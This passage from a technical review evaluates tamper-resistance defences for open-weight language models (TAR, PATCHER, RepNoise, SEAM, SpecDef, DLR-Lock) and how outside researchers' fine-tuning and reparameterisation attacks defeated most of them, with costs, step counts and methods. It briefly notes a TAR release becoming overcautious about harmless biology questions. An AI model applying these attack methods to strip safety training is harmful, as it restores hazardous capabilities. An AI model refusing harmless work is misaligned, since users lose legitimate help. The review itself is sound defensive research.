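TAR did less for refusals, which are closer to what the research assistant needs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 14.7% of a set of harmful test prompts before fine-tuning on harmful conversations and 72.5% after. The TAR version complied with 31.4% before and 63.9% after. TAR therefore lowered compliance after tampering by less than nine percentage points, but more than doubled it before tampering.

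### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In their 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps, up to 5,000 in the longest tests. In the conference version, they claim hundreds. Between the two versions, outside researchers found that the result at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a software library that ignored their random seeds, so their tests had used only data orders already used in training. After they fixed this, the attacker's error stayed high for 500 steps and then became erratic. They also found hazardous text in training data that was supposed to be harmless, and retrained the models without it.

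Resistance to 500 steps is still impressive for a model trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, longer attacks also gave longer protection. But 500 steps of fine-tuning is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a model of similar size for 10,000 steps for under $140, and at that rate 500 steps would cost about $7. A defence that lasts 500 steps would stop people who give up after one failed attempt, but perhaps not someone who can keep fine-tuning overnight.

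### PATCHER and longer simulated attacks

Simulating much longer attacks might give more protection, but TAR would need a lot of compute to do this because it runs a new attack for every correction. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) presents PATCHER, a method that uses each attack many times.

PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The difference is the attack vector *δ*. For the next 1,000 steps, it trains the model on safe answers with this loss:

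*L_defence(θ) = α × L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L_safe(θ)*

The first term trains the model to give safe answers even with the attack vector added to its weights, and the second trains it to give safe answers without the vector. The main experiments used *α* = 0.5. At *α* = 1, training became unstable and the model could become incoherent. After 1,000 defence steps, PATCHER computes a new attack vector from the current weights and starts another cycle, for 15 cycles in total. This takes 15 × 300 = 4,500 attack steps, whereas running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million.

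Its developers support the two design choices with a bound on *σ*, the relative error in the direction that the defence training follows:

*σ ≤ η × [M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)] + terms in η²*

*T_test* and *T_train* are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, and *η* is the learning rate. *M₋* and *M₊* limit how fast the gradients of the attacker's and the defender's losses can change, and *G* limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's. Lengthening the simulated attack shrinks the second part of the bracket. Reusing an attack vector for *k* steps adds only a term proportional to *η²* × *k*, which is small when the learning rate is small. But the proof assumes that both attacks use the same data, and a defender won't know what data a thief has.

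Experiments support both the idea and the caveat. PATCHER gave little protection with simulated attacks of 50 steps and much more with 300, but the gains shrank beyond that. Its developers suggest this is because attacks on different data diverge as they get longer. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) also reports that, in image models, longer simulations better match the direction of later attacks.

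For the main tests, the developers fine-tuned a defended model of 1.5 billion parameters for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, of which 200 were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. They then counted how many harmful requests it fulfilled, using three sets of requests, two of which appear here:

| Harmful requests fulfilled (%) | Set 1, ordinary safety training | Set 1, PATCHER | Set 2, ordinary safety training | Set 2, PATCHER |
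|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack data from the collection used in training | 56.0 | 18.2 | 38.8 | 18.1 |
| Attack data from a second collection | 70.4 | 37.1 | 29.8 | 18.8 |
| Attack data from a third collection | 76.1 | 71.4 | 25.2 | 15.7 |

On the first set of requests, PATCHER cut harmful compliance to 18.2% when the attack resembled the simulated one, but only to 71.4% when the attack used data from the third collection. That same attack produced the lowest figure, 15.7%, on the second set of requests, where even ordinary safety training held compliance to 25.2%. A single percentage for a defence like this is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack data and test requests were used.

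The result also depends on how harm is defined. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. If a 4 counts as well, the 18.2% becomes 30.8%. PATCHER was also weaker on larger models. The harmful rate was 33.1% at 4 billion parameters and 56.4% at 8 billion, though ordinary safety training did much worse at 8 billion (90.7%). Changing only the algorithm that performs the attacker's updates produced overall rates from 4.0% to 44.9%. The developers suggest simulating more kinds of attacker, though a defender can only add attacks that somebody has thought of. This approach worked for TAR. When Tamirisa and colleagues added one troublesome kind of attack to the training, the accuracy that attack restored fell from 58.7% to 29.7%.

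### Scrambling the unwanted content

Other methods do without a simulated attacker and go after the internal activity that an attack would build on. Ordinary safety training seems to leave the model's representation of harmful content intact. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to destroy that representation. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

*L = L_harmless + α × L_noise − β × L_harmful*

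The first term preserves performance on harmless text. The second measures how far the model's internal activity on harmful text is from random noise, so reducing it makes that activity more random. The last term has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers.

Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised the harmfulness score of an undefended chat model with 7 billion parameters from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74. The RepNoise version scored 0.12 or 0.13 after the same fine-tuning. Without the noise term, the score rose to at least 0.70, so training the model only to be bad at harmful answers gave hardly any protection. The protection also vanished when Rosati and colleagues kept the earliest layers fixed during the defence training, so the scrambling had to reach those layers too.

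RepNoise resisted fine-tuning on kinds of harm that Rosati and colleagues had left out of the defence training, as long as the examples came from the same dataset. Fine-tuning on harmful questions from another dataset could break it, and so could stronger fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on written examples, and they call the creation of malicious agents through reinforcement learning a critical topic for future research.

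Circuit breaking works on a similar principle. It trains the model so that its internal activity on harmful input is as unrelated as possible to the original model's. In the refusal tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, a circuit-broken model complied with only 1.4% of the harmful prompts, far fewer than any other model, and it conversed almost as well as the original. After fine-tuning, it complied with 84.8%, more than any other model. A model's resistance to harmful prompts evidently does not predict its resistance to fine-tuning.

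### Models that break when retrained

A defender could also let the attack succeed and make sure that it ruins the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this with a method called SEAM. Let *g_h* be the gradient of the error on harmful answers and *g_b* the gradient of the error on ordinary ones. An attacker's step changes the weights by −*η* × *g_h*, and its effect on the ordinary error is approximately

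*L_b(θ − η × g_h) ≈ L_b(θ) − η × (g_h · g_b)*

SEAM trains a model so that fine-tuning it on harmful data also worsens its performance on ordinary data. It adds to its loss the cosine of the angle between two gradients, one for the error on harmful data and one for the error on ordinary data. This pushes the gradients to point in opposite directions. Their product is then negative, and a fine-tuning step that lowers the error on harmful data raises the error on ordinary data. SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to predict harmful answers badly, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning, which does more damage to the model's ordinary performance.

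Before any attack, SEAM barely reduced performance. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original, and learned harmless new tasks about as well. The model stayed safe under weak attacks, while the strongest pushed its average below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests. When harmful examples made up a fifth of an otherwise ordinary dataset, the original model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6% and the SEAM model's rose to 9.5%, and the SEAM model's general performance did not collapse.

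CTRAP, a related method, simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token, as Zloczower and colleagues describe it. It uses the same two-level objective, but the aim is for harmful fine-tuning to break the model.

Wang, Zhu and Wang report that a destroyed model is extremely hard to repair, but a thief with a copy of the weights doesn't need to repair it. If the first attempt wrecks the model, the thief has lost a few dollars of computation and can start again from the original file with gentler settings. Self-destruction therefore helps only if every attack the thief can afford ends in refusal or collapse. SEAM met this condition for the attacks its developers tried, but they leave open whether it would withstand attacks designed to preserve the model's general ability.

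### What the defender gives up

The computation these defences need is negligible compared with pretraining, at least for small models. In tests by PATCHER's developers, ordinary safety training took an hour. TAR took 2.5 hours and twice the memory, and PATCHER took 2.25 hours, or 1.55 with attack and defence running in parallel on separate chips. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that larger models would need more efficient methods.

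Damage to ordinary ability is a bigger drawback. TAR lowered general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects, though the developer can choose how much to give up for resistance. When Tamirisa and colleagues weighted the resistance and retention terms equally, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on general knowledge, and attacks restored its hazardous knowledge to 39.9%. Quadrupling the resistance term's weight reduced the hazardous knowledge score after attacks to 35.2%, but general knowledge fell to 54.7%. Few companies would ship a noticeably worse product for that improvement. RepNoise and SEAM did far less damage in their developers' tests, but *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that stronger resistance lowered overall performance, and that its method slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

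Legitimate users may lose the ability to adapt the model. Tamirisa and colleagues could still fine-tune the TAR biosecurity model on economics, raising its score from 59.7% to 64.7%, and hardly any hazardous knowledge returned. But they caution that a harmless user whose data happens to contain some of the restricted material could end up with a damaged model. PATCHER interfered with small add-ons, which many people use because they take little compute to train. Its model reached 29.6% on a mathematics test after full fine-tuning, but at most 20.0% with add-ons trained at the same learning rate. The developers suspect that a model trained to be insensitive to changes in its weights doesn't learn enough from small changes.

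This last drawback matters mainly for open-weight models, which people download to adapt. A company that keeps its weights private could accept a model that nobody can fine-tune, so it could use a harsher defence. But as with GRAM, a thief could take the unprotected version that the company keeps for its own work.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a compromise in which the developer releases most of the weights and protects a small, safety-critical part, for instance by encrypting it. The threat model excludes attackers who remove or replace the protected part, so the method would do little to stop a determined thief.

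### Simulating someone who wants an agent

In principle, the two-level objective applies to agency without change. The inner attack would fine-tune the research assistant on records of agents at work, and the outer correction would keep the attacked copy from making useful tool calls. The retention term would preserve the assistant's answers to questions.

The last two goals conflict. TAR lowered general knowledge scores by over 12 points to protect biosecurity, a subject that most questions don't involve. Agency overlaps far more with what the assistant needs, so the loss would probably be larger. The same overlap would make SEAM difficult. It needs the gradients for agent records and ordinary text to oppose each other, but *ZGCM-1* found that general instruction data makes for better agents, which suggests that the two gradients naturally point in similar directions.

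The defender would also have to anticipate many ways of turning the model into an agent, including fine-tuning on a few dozen long records or hundreds of thousands of short ones, and reinforcement learning. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) argues more generally that the simulated attacker may not resemble the real one. At least one method, Token Buncher, addresses harmful reinforcement learning, but TAR, PATCHER, RepNoise and SEAM defend against fine-tuning on written examples.

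Training could aim more modestly to protect only the assistant's habit of declining to act. This leaves its knowledge alone and should do less damage. But TAR achieved least on this kind of limit, and the habit wouldn't stop a scaffold that uses the assistant only for advice, one step at a time.

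## Do tamper-resistant models hold up when other researchers attack them?

Outside researchers have attacked several models whose developers reported resistance to fine-tuning, and most of the reported protection did not hold up. These attacks tested refusals of harmful requests and knowledge of hazardous biology, but none tested limits on agency.

### Running the same attack again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined RepNoise, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, and TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. They attacked the developers' released models, using only the general kind of attack that the developers said these models could resist. They tested TAR only on biology knowledge because its developers had reported little success with refusals.

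Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with its developers' code, data and settings. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples, which the original code had used in the same order every time. They ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range they found, but at two of the three learning rates the most successful run made the model about as harmful as one with no defence.

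TAR did no better. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the biosecurity test to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

A thief needs only one successful run. Suppose an attack works in only one run out of five. The chance that at least one of ten runs works is

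*1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89*

O'Brien and colleagues' experiments imply a price of roughly $14 for 1,000 steps on a model of this size, so the ten runs would cost about $140.

Other small changes mattered too. When Qi and colleagues rewrote the attack using a popular fine-tuning library, it became more successful and more consistent, and RepNoise gave no visible protection. In some of the failed attacks that TAR's developers had run, the weight updates became enormous in the first few steps, and Qi and colleagues suspect that this broke the model before it could relearn anything. A slightly different training schedule avoided the problem and restored most of the knowledge every time. TAR's resistance at those settings therefore seems to have depended on the attacker making a mistake that a competent engineer would notice and correct.

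### Knowledge that was still there

Qi and colleagues also found signs that TAR and RepNoise had hidden the knowledge they were supposed to remove. The standard biosecurity test is multiple choice, and the software checks which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability. By this measure, an early release of TAR scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues then asked the same questions in the model's ordinary chat format and had either GPT-4o or human readers pick out the answers from its replies. Accuracy rose above 45% without any change to the weights. A later release no longer had this weakness, but it had become overcautious about harmless biology questions.

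Fine-tuning on data without the restricted material gave a similar result. After training on 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model regained most of its biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning on the text its developers had chosen for it to keep. Qi and colleagues argue that if a model has lost some information, training on data that does not contain it should not bring it back. In this report's terms, both defences suppressed the ability rather than removing it, and a customer who fine-tunes such a model for an innocent purpose might restore it by accident.

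### The worst of 360 trials

Qi and colleagues tested only two defences, and may have picked weak ones. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *TamperBench*, though only of refusals. They used nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with defences. Most of the attacks fine-tuned the model, some on harmless data to imitate a careless customer, and one altered the model's internal activity instead. Software tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model, so each model faced 360 trials.

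They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which gives each reply to a harmful request a score from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a reply scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. But an attack can also wreck a model so badly that it agrees to everything and knows nothing. Hossain and colleagues therefore accepted a trial only if the model kept most of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning:

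*worst case = highest harmfulness among trials in which A_after ≥ 0.9 × A_before*

Here *A* is accuracy on 560 questions from that test. A model that scored 45% before the attack must still score at least 40.5% afterwards. Without this limit, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B after one of the attacks was one whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%, so its advice would presumably have been useless.

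Even with this limit, the worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models, and was between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data gave an average score of 0.35, while deliberate attacks averaged 0.85. Bigger models were no safer in a few preliminary trials. An add-on trained on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93.

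Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the developers' recommended settings. On the two models that already had post-training, four defences barely changed the average score under deliberate attack. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Defences did better when the attack was weak. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against an attack limited to 64 training steps, with only 2% harmful data. Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A full-strength attack still raised the harmfulness of all these tuned models to at least 0.82. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be worth using against customers who remove a limit by accident, though this is a much easier problem than theft.

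### Resistance or damage?

TAR looks somewhat better than the other defences in *TamperBench*. The version its developers released had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute eight points of this loss to badly formatted answers and the rest to incorrect ones.

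The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting point, so an attacked TAR model only had to stay above about 16%. StrongREJECT measures whether a reply is convincing, and a model this weak can give convincing replies that are wrong. TAR may therefore have prevented more real harm than its harmfulness score suggests, but only by making the model bad at nearly everything. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models to between 7% and 9% on MMLU-Pro, and their average harmfulness under attack was still at least 0.70.

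Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tried to combine safety and ability in a single number. They fine-tuned eleven models on hazardous biology for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each point *t* they calculated

*resistance(t) = (1 − biosecurity accuracy) × general ability*

and then took the area under this curve over the whole run, scaled so that it works like an average. A model that holds out for 400 steps and then collapses gets more credit than one that collapses at step 50, which a test at the end of the run would miss.

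TAR scored lowest, at either 0.145 or 0.161 (Dahlgren and Muhamed report both figures). Its biosecurity accuracy averaged about 8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model was presumably failing to produce valid answers much of the time. The best of the three defended models, trained with a method that disturbs the model's internal activity, scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama model scored 0.316. With 100 questions per test, that difference is too small to be meaningful.

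However, a small model that never knew much biology gets a high safety score on this measure even if it doesn't resist tampering. The two top-ranked models, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen3 1.7B, are both small and undefended, so the ranking is poor evidence of which models resist tampering. It does confirm that TAR damages ordinary ability. Qi and colleagues found the same damage on a wider range of tasks than TAR's developers had used. They also saw that the TAR-trained model answered some harmful requests that the original would have refused.

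### 126 steps or 10,000?

Pretraining filters seemed to be the exception, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Domenic Rosati, who had led the work on RepNoise, later attacked one of these models along with ten others. The filtered model lasted about 126 steps (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*).

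The researchers split the biosecurity test into 1,020 questions for training and 255 for testing. They fine-tuned each model on the training questions, six per step, until it answered more than 60% of the test questions correctly or had completed three passes through the training set (510 steps). They repeated this at several learning rates. The table shows the average number of steps for six of the models.

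| Model | Accuracy before attack (%) | Steps at lowest learning rate | Steps at second-highest | Steps at highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM, an unlearning method | 20.4 | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1 | 300 | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | Over 510 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0 | Over 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8 | Not reported | Over 510 | 126 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 48.2 | 93 | 20 | 10 |

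Most of the defences held out to the end at the lowest learning rate, but this offers little protection because an attacker can choose a higher one. At ordinary settings, most unlearned models reached 60% within a few dozen steps. TAR took two or three times as long, and it also lasted about 126 steps at one of the lower learning rates.

The filtered model gave way much sooner than O'Brien and colleagues had found, probably mostly because the attackers used different training data and measured success differently. The learning rate does not explain the difference, because O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between the two highest in the table.

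O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific text, with up to 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 tokens per step. Their model had to learn facts from papers and then use them to answer questions. Rosati and colleagues trained on exam questions from the same collection as the test. By step 126, the filtered model had seen 126 × 6 = 756 questions, less than one full pass through the training set. It can hardly have learned a whole field from so few short questions, but it could have learned how the exam works.

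That would have helped a lot, because the exam is easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. So in their own tests, they either dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, or had the model judge each answer without seeing the others. Rosati and colleagues used the ordinary questions. The filtered model started at 40.8%, so it needed to gain only 19 percentage points to reach the target score, while the ELM model needed to gain 40.

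O'Brien and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained filtered models on documents containing deliberately false biology. They hoped to reduce the models' knowledge further, but scores on the biosecurity tests often went up. They suspect the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

The two results are compatible, because both step counts depend on more than the model. The test by O'Brien and colleagues is more relevant to someone seeking hazardous knowledge, who needs the facts. The comparison by Rosati and colleagues is still useful for ranking defences under one attack, though the models differ in more than their defences. The filtered model has a different design and much less pretraining than Llama, and Rosati and colleagues note that its unfiltered counterpart also needed high learning rates to learn at all. The filter may therefore not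 account for all of the filtered model's slowness to learn.

### The gap between claims and outside tests

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on defences that developers add after pretraining. According to the review, developers often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples, but in other researchers' tests the best have lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many failed within dozens. The defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

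The gap is a little smaller than it sounds, because one training step can use many examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples is only about 300 steps. But the difference in units doesn't explain the gap for TAR, whose developers first claimed resistance to 5,000 *steps*, or for RepNoise, which failed on the same examples in a different order.

Casper and O'Brien also led the work on filtered models, so they have an interest in the conclusion that filtering works better than later training. Independent tests by Qi, Hossain and their colleagues support one half of that conclusion, that later training holds up poorly. O'Brien and colleagues expected the need for suitable training data to be the real obstacle for an attacker, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether this would delay an attacker for long.

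An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that tampering that takes fewer resources than fine-tuning could also defeat refusals in models trained with TAR or SEAM, although TAR held up better. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same general weakness in three other models, two of which had undergone special safety training. Making fine-tuning harder may therefore only lead a thief to use an easier method.

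Qi and colleagues want developers of AI defences to specify which changes to the weights a defence should withstand, much as ratings for burglary-resistant safes specify what a safe can withstand. One common rating, TL-15, certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes, and people understand that the safe can still be opened. Qi and colleagues recommend repeating each attack with different random seeds, designing attacks for the particular defence, measuring safety in several ways, and checking a wide range of ordinary abilities for damage. They also want developers to emphasise the worst result instead of the average. In the first version of the TAR study, 20 of the 28 attacks included in the average were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset.

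### What carries over to agency

None of these experiments required an attacked model to use a tool or complete a multi-step task. Hossain and colleagues scored individual replies, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the biosecurity questions do not test agentic tool use. The experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about whether a limit on agency would survive, and that evidence is stronger for some limits than for others.

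The case that tampering would remove limits on agency is strongest for the version of the research assistant that has full agentic training and has learned to decline tasks. Declining to search a trial registry is a refusal, and deliberate tampering largely removed refusals from every model in *TamperBench*. Developers have put years of work into refusals of dangerous requests, so it would be surprising if a newer habit of refusing harmless tasks were harder to remove.

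Tampering usually does some damage, and small errors add up in long tasks. If an attack lowers the share of steps that an agent gets right from 99% to 98%, the change would barely show in a test of single replies, but the chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake falls from about 61% to 36%. A loss of ability within the 10% that Hossain and colleagues allowed could therefore ruin an agent. For this reason, defences such as SEAM, which make harmful fine-tuning damage the model, might work better for agency than for dangerous advice. However, a thief might well repair the damaged model by fine-tuning it on records of agents at work, which none of these studies tried.

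The evidence from biology probably overstates how durable the limit would be for a model that has *unlearned* agency. A person who teaches a model to pass a biology exam has gained little if the model still lacks the facts. With agency, much of what the thief wants is for the model to learn how a task works from practice examples. The fast relearning that Rosati and colleagues measured may therefore be a better guide to agency than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The little direct evidence available supports this. Chung and colleagues restored tool calls in many areas with 100 examples from a single area, in about 50 updates, but those updates were larger than the steps in the relearning comparison, and the model had no defence against fine-tuning.

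Filtering pretraining data is harder to judge. Like O'Brien and colleagues, Casper and colleagues think that filtering works better for fields of knowledge than for simple tendencies, but they leave open whether it can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. Agency is clearly such an ability, so the good results for biology are little evidence about whether filtering can limit it.

The problems with testing apply to limits on agency more directly than the results do. An early TAR model seemed to lack knowledge until Qi and colleagues changed the question format, and format mattered just as much when Qin and colleagues ran base models as agents. A serious test would have to use several scaffolds before and after each attack and, as Hossain and colleagues did, search for the attacker's best settings.

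This would be expensive. Running 360 trials on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take 180,000 agent runs for one model, many of them dozens of steps long, whereas marking a multiple-choice answer costs almost nothing. A tester could save most of the money by using single tool calls to find the few most effective attacks, then trying only those on long tasks. This would miss attacks that restore planning without improving single tool calls, but the tester would still learn more about the research assistant than from another round of biology questions.

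## Is there a limit in principle to what training can protect?

Most of the defences that outsiders have attacked failed, but that may only be because nobody has found a good one yet. A mathematical limit would be better evidence of what training can protect. Rosati and colleagues propose one in the same paper that compared how fast eleven models relearned biosecurity knowledge. Their theory covers fine-tuning in general, but their experiments used biosecurity questions, harmful requests and image generation, not agency.

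### Curvature and the number of steps

Rosati and colleagues measure resistance as the number of training steps an attacker needs. Each step changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the loss, which is the model's error on the attacker's examples. The shape of the loss limits the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Where the loss curves sharply, a large step overshoots the low point and lands higher up on the other side. If the curvature in the sharpest direction is *L*, the best learning rate for simple gradient descent is about 1/*L*, and above 2/*L* the error can grow with every step.

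Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The curvature along the first weight limits the attacker to a learning rate of about 0.01. Each step moves the second weight 1% of the remaining distance to its best value, so getting it 99% of the way there takes about 460 steps. If the curvature along the first weight rises to 10,000, the same progress takes about 46,000 steps.

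For smooth losses in general, Rosati and colleagues use a standard result:

*steps = (L × distance)² / ε²*

Here *distance* is how far the starting weights are from weights that suit the attacker's task, and *ε* is how flat the loss must be before the attacker stops. If the loss is bowl-shaped and the attacker uses the best method that relies only on slopes, the number of steps grows with the square root of *L* instead. Both formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, but an attacker may need fewer, so the claim that curvature slows real attacks also depends on experiments.

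A defender could try to increase the distance training must cover, or surround the weights with dead ends where training gets stuck. Rosati and colleagues argue that pretrained weights are already close to good weights for most tasks, and that dead ends are rare and too hard to find, which leaves curvature as the defender's remaining option.

### SpecDef

Two sets of weights can produce identical outputs but differ greatly in curvature. For example, a model that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b* returns six times the input whether *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 or *a* = 2,000 and *b* = 0.003. But adding 0.001 to *b* changes the first model's output by 0.002 times the input, and the second model's by 2 times the input. Training the second model therefore requires much smaller steps.

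SpecDef (spectral deformation) applies this idea to large models. A layer's largest singular value is the most it stretches any input. Rosati and colleagues prove that the curvature of the loss is at least this value times a factor that depends on the rest of the network, though the factor can be close to zero. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a number *α* and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. On a model with 20 billion parameters, this took less than 15 seconds.

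If *α* is large enough, no learning rate works for the attacker, because a high rate wrecks the model and a low one changes it too little to have any effect. Many language models already fail to learn at rates below about one in a million.

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge. Without SpecDef, the model relearned enough to score over 60% within about 120 steps at every learning rate tested. With *α* = 10,000, the model broke down within about a dozen steps in every run and finished at around 20%, no better than guessing. Before any attack, SpecDef changed scores on general benchmarks by no more than about a point, even at much higher values of *α*. Three training algorithms designed to cope with curvature also failed once *α* was high enough.

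A weak setting can make harmful fine-tuning faster than it would be with no protection. With *α* = 1,000, fine-tuning on harmful conversations at the lowest learning rate took 33 steps on average, compared with 293 for the unprotected model. The resulting model was at least as harmful, although some runs also damaged it.

SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which Rosati and colleagues count as a limitation. This could be an advantage over TAR and SEAM for limiting agency, because SpecDef works the same way whatever the attacker wants to teach the model. The company behind the research assistant could apply it to the copy that serves customers, so that a thief could not simply fine-tune it on records of agents at work. Nobody has tested this, and it would not protect against a scaffold that doesn't change the weights.

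### What a knowledgeable attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef is not secure against someone who recognises it. A defender might hope to hide the change better, but their main theorem limits what hiding can achieve. Let *n* be the number of layers and *M* the largest singular value in any of them. An attacker who knows that the defender has raised the curvature can achieve this reduction without changing the model's outputs:

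*M → M^(1/k), by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers*

Suppose *M* is 10,000 and the network has 32 layers. (A layer here is a single weight matrix, and large language models have hundreds.) With *k* = 2, the attacker adds at most 32 layers and the largest singular value falls to 100. With *k* = 4, at most 96 added layers bring it down to 10. If the defender made *M* 10,000 times larger, raising it to 100 million, the maximum number of added layers needed to reach 100 would only triple, from 32 to 96.

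A second theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. Under standard assumptions, only the weights can raise curvature without limit, because the inputs and the fixed functions between layers have bounded effects. Any defence that relies on very high curvature must therefore produce it through the weights, which an attacker can change to reduce it again.

Rosati and colleagues measured how much an attacker must add to a model to undo SpecDef. When they had applied it to a single layer of the Llama model, one added layer made relearning possible again at *α* = 100,000, two at a million and three at a billion. Undoing it across a whole model required a larger addition, because moderate stretching in many layers multiplies. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, which SpecDef had already enlarged to 876 million, the attacker had to make it about four times larger again at *α* = 100,000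 and about ten times at 10 million. At the highest setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

A good gaming computer can handle that. Larger models would need rented chips, but the earlier estimate for fine-tuning Goedel-Prover-V2 was under $100, and even ten times that would be less than $1,000.

Rosati and colleagues therefore rule out raising curvature as a guarantee against a capable adversary such as a state. They still recommend it to stop people from removing safeguards by accident, and they expect it to deter attackers with little skill or money.

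### Defences outside the theorem

The theorem does not cover TAR, RepNoise or the other earlier defences, because these do not work by raising curvature. Rosati and colleagues found that the singular values of the defended models were similar to those of an undefended model. The defences seem to have made the loss unusually flat in the directions that matter for the forbidden task, so each fine-tuning step makes little progress.

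That flatness was fragile. Rosati and colleagues took seven defended models that had all lasted the full 510 steps and rewrote their weights in a way that kept the outputs the same but raised the curvature slightly. Six of the models then relearned biosecurity in 23 to 196 steps on average. The seventh, TAR, reached only 51% and broke down in at least one run. This is strong evidence against these defences, but it doesn't prove that every defence of this kind must fail.

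Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, give a more general reason for doubt. A defender who wants weights that resist training has to find them by training, and the attacker can use the same tools. They tried to find such weights for a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits, using 29 settings of the penalty and three learning rates. Training never found weights that were both hard to change and faithful to the original outputs, although one can write such weights down by hand. But an informed attacker can easily recognise and reverse weights that are simple enough to write down.

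Their own method, DLR-Lock, makes each training step need more memory or computation. A computer running a model can discard intermediate results as it goes, but during training it has to keep them or calculate them again. DLR-Lock produces many more of these results by replacing a large block in every layer with a chain of around 140 thin ones that have about as many weights in total. In a model with 8 billion parameters, this made reading a prompt take 1.2 to 2.4 times as long, depending on the prompt's length.

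Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned a locked model with 0.6 billion parameters on general text. To reach the locked model's best result, the unlocked model needed 4.8 times fewer tokens. The locked model also needed a third more computation per token, so the cost rose by a factor of at least

*4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4*

The measured running time differed by a factor of 109, but Sakamoto and colleagues say this overstates the difference for a well-equipped attacker. The locked model never matched the unlocked model's best result. Locking also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 40.3% to 36.8%.

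A factor of 6.4 would raise the cost of a $100 attack to $640. Converting the model back to its ordinary form costs about as much as locking it did, but only one person has to do it.

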